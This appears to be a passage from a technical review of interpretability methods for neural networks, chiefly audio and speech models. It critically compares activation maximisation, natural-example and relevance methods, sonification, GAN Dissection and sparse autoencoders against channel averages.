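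Golik and colleagues could also interpret the second layer because their first-layer filters selected narrow frequency bands. When they sorted the channels by frequency, many second-layer filters looked like detectors for the start or end of a speech sound. This works only when the previous layer has an interpretable order, which third and later layers rarely have.

### Searching for the strongest input

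Activation maximisation searches for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the goal and the search step as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x) \qquad\qquad x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for the input $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, it calculates how a small change in every pixel or sample would affect the unit, then moves all of them in the direction that raises the activation. The network's weights stay fixed.

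Activation maximisation needs no search for a first-layer filter, because the input of a given L2 norm that produces the largest output is a scaled copy of the filter. The method therefore extends filter visualisation to deeper units, whose weights are hard to interpret directly.

The limit on the input strongly affects the result. Without one, making the input larger would keep raising the activation. If each sample may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best input for the filter [0.9, 0.1, −0.8, −0.05] is [1, 1, −1, −1]. The tiny weights then affect the input as much as the large ones, and a smooth filter produces a square wave. Similar problems occur in deep image networks. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes activation-maximising images that have extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns and differ greatly from real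 images.

Researchers therefore add a penalty, or regulariser. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general form as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \mathcal{L}(x)-\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the activation, $\mathcal{R}$ measures how unrealistic the input is, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A common choice for $\mathcal{R}$ is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It removes noise but also suppresses genuine edges. In speech, the same penalty would work against an [s], whose samples change rapidly.

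Another option is to search only among the outputs of a separate generative network. The results look realistic, but Fel and colleagues point out that it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generative one. A speech GAN already includes a generator, so a researcher could search its latent variables for the sound that most strongly activates a unit in the Q-network. The sound would still reflect both networks, but they were trained together. Beguš and colleagues used almost the same search to reproduce the syllable from the brain stem experiment, but they looked for similarity to a target sound rather than strong activation.

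### A digit network trained without labels

Liu, Laydevant and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Training with a Self-Defined Target*, applied activation maximisation to networks that learned handwritten digits without labels. For each image, the $k$ output neurons with the highest adjusted responses receive a target of 1 and all others a target of 0:

$$d_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i-H_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

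Here $y_i$ is the neuron's output. The adjustment $H_i$ rises if the neuron wins too often and falls if it wins too rarely. This prevents a few neurons from winning for every image. Training then moves the outputs towards these targets.

Liu and colleagues compared a network with a single layer of weights and one with an additional hidden layer, each with 2,000 output neurons. They generated maximising images for 20 neurons from each network, the two that responded most strongly to each digit. The images from the two-layer network showed whole digits with clear outlines, while those from the one-layer network emphasised extreme pixel values and sometimes left out part of a digit. The two-layer network was also more accurate (96.6% compared with 95.8%), which Liu and colleagues attribute to its clearer features.

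The images fit this explanation but only weakly support it. The 20 neurons were the strongest of 2,000, and choosing them required labels even though training did not. In the one-layer network, a neuron's maximising image depends only on its own weights, and a search with limited pixel values tends to push pixels towards those limits whatever the neuron has learned. Some of the difference between the two sets of images could therefore come from the method. Both networks were also fully connected, so the images do not show the filters of the convolutional network that Liu and colleagues also trained, which reached 99.2%.

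Their plots of first-layer weights more directly show an effect of training without labels. In a one-layer network trained with labels, the weights looked like blurred digits, because all 200 neurons for a digit had the same target. Without labels, only the winning neurons had a target of 1, and their weights resembled individual styles of handwriting.

### How much the images help people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether maximising images help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw reference images for one feature map of Inception V1, an image classifier. These were either artificial images made by activation maximisation or photographs that produced extreme responses. Participants then judged which of two new photographs activated the map more strongly.

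Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with artificial images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When they saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for artificial images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and feature maps chosen because they looked easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

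The test somewhat favours photographs, because the images participants judged were also photographs with extreme responses. A participant could succeed by matching similar scenes without knowing what the unit detects. Supporters of activation maximisation argue that artificial images isolate the cause of a response. Photographs of dogs, for example, usually contain both eyes and faces, so they do not show which one the unit responds to.

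Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of it, each partly covered by a square in a different position. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more strongly. In the main experiment, 50 crowdsourced participants worked with each type of reference image.

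| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| artificial | 67–68% |
| photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

The alternatives included mixtures of artificial images and photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Artificial images helped, but no more than the alternatives. Participants were correct 60% of the time without any references, probably because they could guess that covering the main object would matter most. All the reference types therefore added only six to eight percentage points, which makes differences between them hard to detect. The study doesn't support the claim that artificial images are better at showing causes, but it doesn't rule out a small advantage.

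### Whether the network treats the images normally

A maximising image can also mislead if the network processes it differently from real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this for the output units of Inception V1, each of which stands for one known class. They compared the activations in every layer for a real image of a class with those for the artificial image of that class. If $s$ is the average rank correlation between activations, their normalised similarity can be written as

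$$\frac{s_{\text{artificial, same class}}-s_{\text{real, other class}}}{s_{\text{real, same class}}-s_{\text{real, other class}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the artificial image resembles real images of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than images of a different class do. The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most of the network, an artificial cat's activations thus resembled a real cat's no more than an aeroplane's did, even though the artificial cat strongly activated the "cat" output.

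Geirhos and colleagues accept that artificial images may differ from natural ones in simple features such as texture, but the mismatch they found extended into layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. They also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its maximising images no longer reflect its normal behaviour.

They then proved a more general limit. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know the inputs that produce these two values. For any other input, guessing 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently in between.

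This rules out a guarantee, but activation-maximising images may still be useful for the networks people train in practice. Borowski's participants were right 82% of the time with such images, although they only had to distinguish very strong responses from very weak ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses, confirming those hypotheses with other methods, and always showing real examples alongside the images.

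### Attempts to make the images more realistic

Some researchers have responded by changing the search. Fel and colleagues describe every image by its spatial frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method fixes the magnitudes at the average for natural photographs and searches only over the phases. This prevents the search from adding too much fine detail, and the method produced recognisable images for large networks on which earlier methods had failed. They chose to fix the magnitudes because experiments had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase, so the method may not carry over to sound.

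In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect real images that strongly activate the unit and, instead of maximising its activation, search for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of the real images. They compare the distributions by sorting the values of each channel and penalising differences between values of the same rank. Repeating a pattern across the whole image no longer helps, because it would create more high values than real images have. The method can also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the grass behind an animal does not appear just because it is common in the photographs. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

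This reply is partly a concession to the case for natural examples, since the method starts from them. The method's images would probably do better on the check by Geirhos and colleagues, but that would be weaker evidence than usual because the search directly optimises something close to what the check measures. Repeating the prediction tests with these images would show whether people learn anything from them that they don't learn from the real examples.

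### Strongest-response examples

To study a unit with natural examples, a researcher passes a collection of images or recordings through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most. This requires no search for an artificial input. Gao and colleagues applied this method to the fifth convolutional layer of their video network. Unit 33 responded most to buses and unit 57 to cats, although the network had received no labels.

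Gao and colleagues showed only six units, so it is unclear how common such units were. The training videos were also not a random sample, because they came from YouTube searches based on the PASCAL VOC categories. The strongest responses were sought in PASCAL VOC too, so the network had already been trained on many examples of these objects, though without their names.

Describing hundreds of units by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Network Dissection, for example, measures how well units in an image network match a list of visual concepts. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) automated the description of 32 neurons in each of two music classifiers trained with labels. For each neuron, they collected clips with at least 60% of its maximum activation and clips with at most 20%. A program then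 searched for a combination of tags, such as "soft" and "melodic", that separated the two groups. They accepted a description if at least half of the new clips that matched it strongly activated the neuron, and found such descriptions for several neurons.

The tags come from the same 57 acoustic measurements that the classifiers received as input. A neuron with random weights also combines these measurements, so it might match some tags. Repeating the procedure on untrained classifiers would show how many of the descriptions depend on learning.

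The inputs that activate a unit most strongly don't show its weaker responses. A unit that responds most to cats may respond moderately to many other things, and those moderate responses may affect later layers.

### Gradient relevance maps

A relevance map shows which parts of a particular input influence an output. In its simplest form, it is the gradient of an output score with respect to each sample of the sound. Muckenhirn and colleagues used a variant called guided backpropagation, which removes negative gradients at each ReLU. They applied it to networks trained on TIMIT, one to classify speech sounds and another to identify speakers.

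Yadav reports that listeners could not make sense of the resulting signals, but analysis showed that the signals contained the periodicity of the voice. The relevant information was in the formants for the speech-sound network and in F0 for the speaker network. Relevance maps can thus distinguish what two networks use for different tasks, which neither a filter plot nor a channel average does directly.

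Attribution methods need a score to start from, such as the Q-network's output for one code in ciwGAN. For networks without such outputs, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed scoring how well the network's output for a changed input matches its output for the original. The attribution method then calculates how relevant each part of the input is to that match.

Geirhos and colleagues note that many relevance methods have failed simple sanity checks. With speech, the gradient may contain the voice's periodicity whatever the network's weights, because the set of active ReLUs changes with the vibrations of the sound. An untrained copy of the network would test this too.

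### Sonification

Yadav's method turns a single feature map back into sound. The network has 11 convolutional layers and works on raw recordings. Yadav trained one version with labels for sound events and another with a contrastive task, in which the network learned to match two segments of the same recording.

To sonify a map, the method passes a recording through the network and stores all feature maps. Some layers are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the highest of several neighbouring values, and the method also records where those values were. It then sets every map in the chosen layer to zero except one, and works backwards to the input. At each layer, it puts any pooled values back in their original places, applies ReLU, and passes the result through a transposed convolution with the layer's own weights, so no further training is needed.

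In the early layers, both networks had maps that selected frequency bands. In the network trained with labels, the most recognisable sounds came from layers 3 to 7, and layers 8 to 11 produced mostly high-frequency noise. The contrastive network still gave recognisable sounds in its deepest layers. One map removed the background music from a song but kept the rap vocals, and another removed heavy thumps from a dance track.

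Yadav measured the similarity between a recording $x$ and its sonification $y$ by their coherence at each frequency:

$$C_{xy}(f)=\frac{|P_{xy}(f)|^2}{P_{xx}(f)\,P_{yy}(f)}$$

$P_{xx}$ and $P_{yy}$ are the strength of each signal at that frequency, and $P_{xy}$ measures how consistently the two vary together. The average coherence over the five most coherent frequencies fell with depth in both networks, but more slowly in the contrastive one. This supports the impression from listening, though the procedure itself contributes to the similarity. The stored pooling positions come from the original recording, so they carry some of its timing into the sonification even if the weights contribute little. For several maps, sonifications from the earliest saved stage of training already contained nearly the full range of frequencies, so what a trained map removes is more informative than what it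 keeps.

To check that the sonifications contain important parts of the sound, Yadav subtracted them from the recordings. The network then recognised sound events much less accurately. However, Yadav had scaled each sonification to its recording's peak level, so subtracting it could change the input drastically even when the map was only weakly active. Subtracting unrelated sounds at the same level would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from disturbing the input alone.

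Sonification and channel averages have complementary limits. Yadav could not get usable sound from a whole layer at once, but the average works at that scale. Sonification would also be difficult to apply to WaveGAN's discriminator or Q-network, because these networks shorten their series with strides instead of pooling, and Yadav found that strides gave much worse sonifications.

### GAN Dissection

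GAN Dissection, the method with which Bau and colleagues made objects appear and disappear in generated images, finds the relevant feature maps by overlap. For each map, one marks the area where its activation is above a threshold, and a separate network trained with labels marks the area of each object. The agreement is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

For sound, stretches of time replace areas. If a map is active at four time points, an [s] covers four, and three of these are shared, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6.

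The overlap is only a correlation, and the causal evidence comes from changing the maps. Beguš and Zhou's division of the Conv4 maps is an obvious place to try this on speech. One could set the maps that are active mainly during the [s] to zero, measure whether the noise disappears while the vowel remains, and then repeat this with random groups of the same size.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far mostly treat one channel as one unit. A layer may instead represent a property as a pattern over many channels, and each channel may take part in many patterns. This would let the layer represent more properties than it has channels, provided that only a few are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns. For the channel values $x$ at one moment, it calculates

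$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The list $f(x)$ has many more entries, called features, than there are channels, but the function $\sigma$ allows only a few of them to be active at a time. For two channels with the values [0, 2, 0, 2] and [2, 0, 2, 0], a separate feature could represent each of the two alternating states. Both features would then preserve the rhythm that the channel average loses.

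*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 12 encoder layers of HuBERT and of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained with transcriptions. The training data consisted of about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 could be active per frame. Each feature has a value for every frame, so one can plot it over time. In the eleventh layer of HuBERT, for example, one feature marked the beginning of speech and another the end.

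Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the same layer from a different random start to test whether the features depend on chance. They counted a feature as recovered if a feature in the second set was active on largely the same data. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for HuBERT.

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from a different random start | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
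| Matched by a feature from Whisper | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Aparin and colleagues conclude that more than half of the features are stable, but in this table that is true only of layers 10 and 12. In the first layer, most features changed with the random start, so researchers should be cautious about interpreting any one feature there as a unit of the network.

Single features sometimes matched a familiar category. One feature in HuBERT's fourth layer, for example, detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6. More complex properties were spread across many features. Between 10 and 150 features were enough to identify a speaker's gender or the presence of noise, but erasing such information completely from a layer generally required removing around 2,000. In recordings of people saying letters, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features (19%) to erase "A" almost entirely.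 The other vowels remained recognisable until the researchers had removed more than 27% of the features, so the features for different vowels are partly separate.

Their result for phonemes is harder to judge. They assigned a phoneme to a feature if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. A frame counted as correct if at least one of its active features had the right phoneme. By this measure, accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. A frame can have dozens of active features, so some matches will occur by chance. Shuffling the phoneme labels among the features would show how many.

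Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. To test whether autoencoder features cause this error, Aparin and colleagues took the 100 features that best predicted it and shifted them in the opposite direction. This reduced false detections from 37% to about 12% on average over three collections of sounds, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A simpler shift calculated without the autoencoder's features reduced false detections to 22%. Tripling the strength of the feature-based shift raised the word error rate to 98.4%, so fewer false detections alone do not show that an intervention is precise.

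Naming the features remains difficult, especially for speech. *AR&D* (2026) automatically names features in models that combine audio and language by captioning the clips that best represent each feature and summarising the captions. Aparin and colleagues tried a similar procedure and got useful names such as "birds chirping", but it described a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* avoids captions by relating features to measured pitch, loudness and spectral centroid. Phonetic measurements could be used in the same way for the layers of a speech GAN.

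Sparse autoencoders may not suit every network. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec but left it out because its latent representation was not sparse enough. A channel average does not require a sparse representation. It also involves no training, so its result does not depend on random initialisation.

### Comparison with channel averages

The table compares the methods by what they can show about an unlabelled network. It omits probes and canonical correlation, which are better for testing whether a layer contains a property that one can already measure.

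| Method | What it inspects | Labels needed | Time course kept | Units or layers | Cause tested | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel average | activity during one input | no | yes | whole layer | only if one also changes the input or the layer | When is this layer active? |
| Filter visualisation | weights | no | only within the filter | single filters, or their sum | no | What does the layer nearest the data pick out? |
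| Activation maximisation | an artificial input found by search | no | only within the artificial input | usually single units | what drives the unit, but not its effect on the output | What could activate this unit most? |
| Strongest-response examples | real inputs | only for automatic naming | no | single units | no | What activates this unit most in real data? |
| Relevance map | gradient of an output score | usually, to give the output a meaning | yes | one output of the whole network | estimated for small changes to the input | Which parts of this input affect the output? |
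| Sonification | one feature map turned back into sound | no | yes | single maps | only with a subtraction test | What does this map keep of the sound? |
| GAN Dissection | feature maps and objects in the output | yes, to locate the objects | yes, when applied to sound | single maps or groups | yes, by switching maps on or off | Which maps produce this part of the output? |
| Sparse autoencoder | patterns across channels | only for naming | yes | features within a layer | only if one changes the features | Which properties does this layer combine? |
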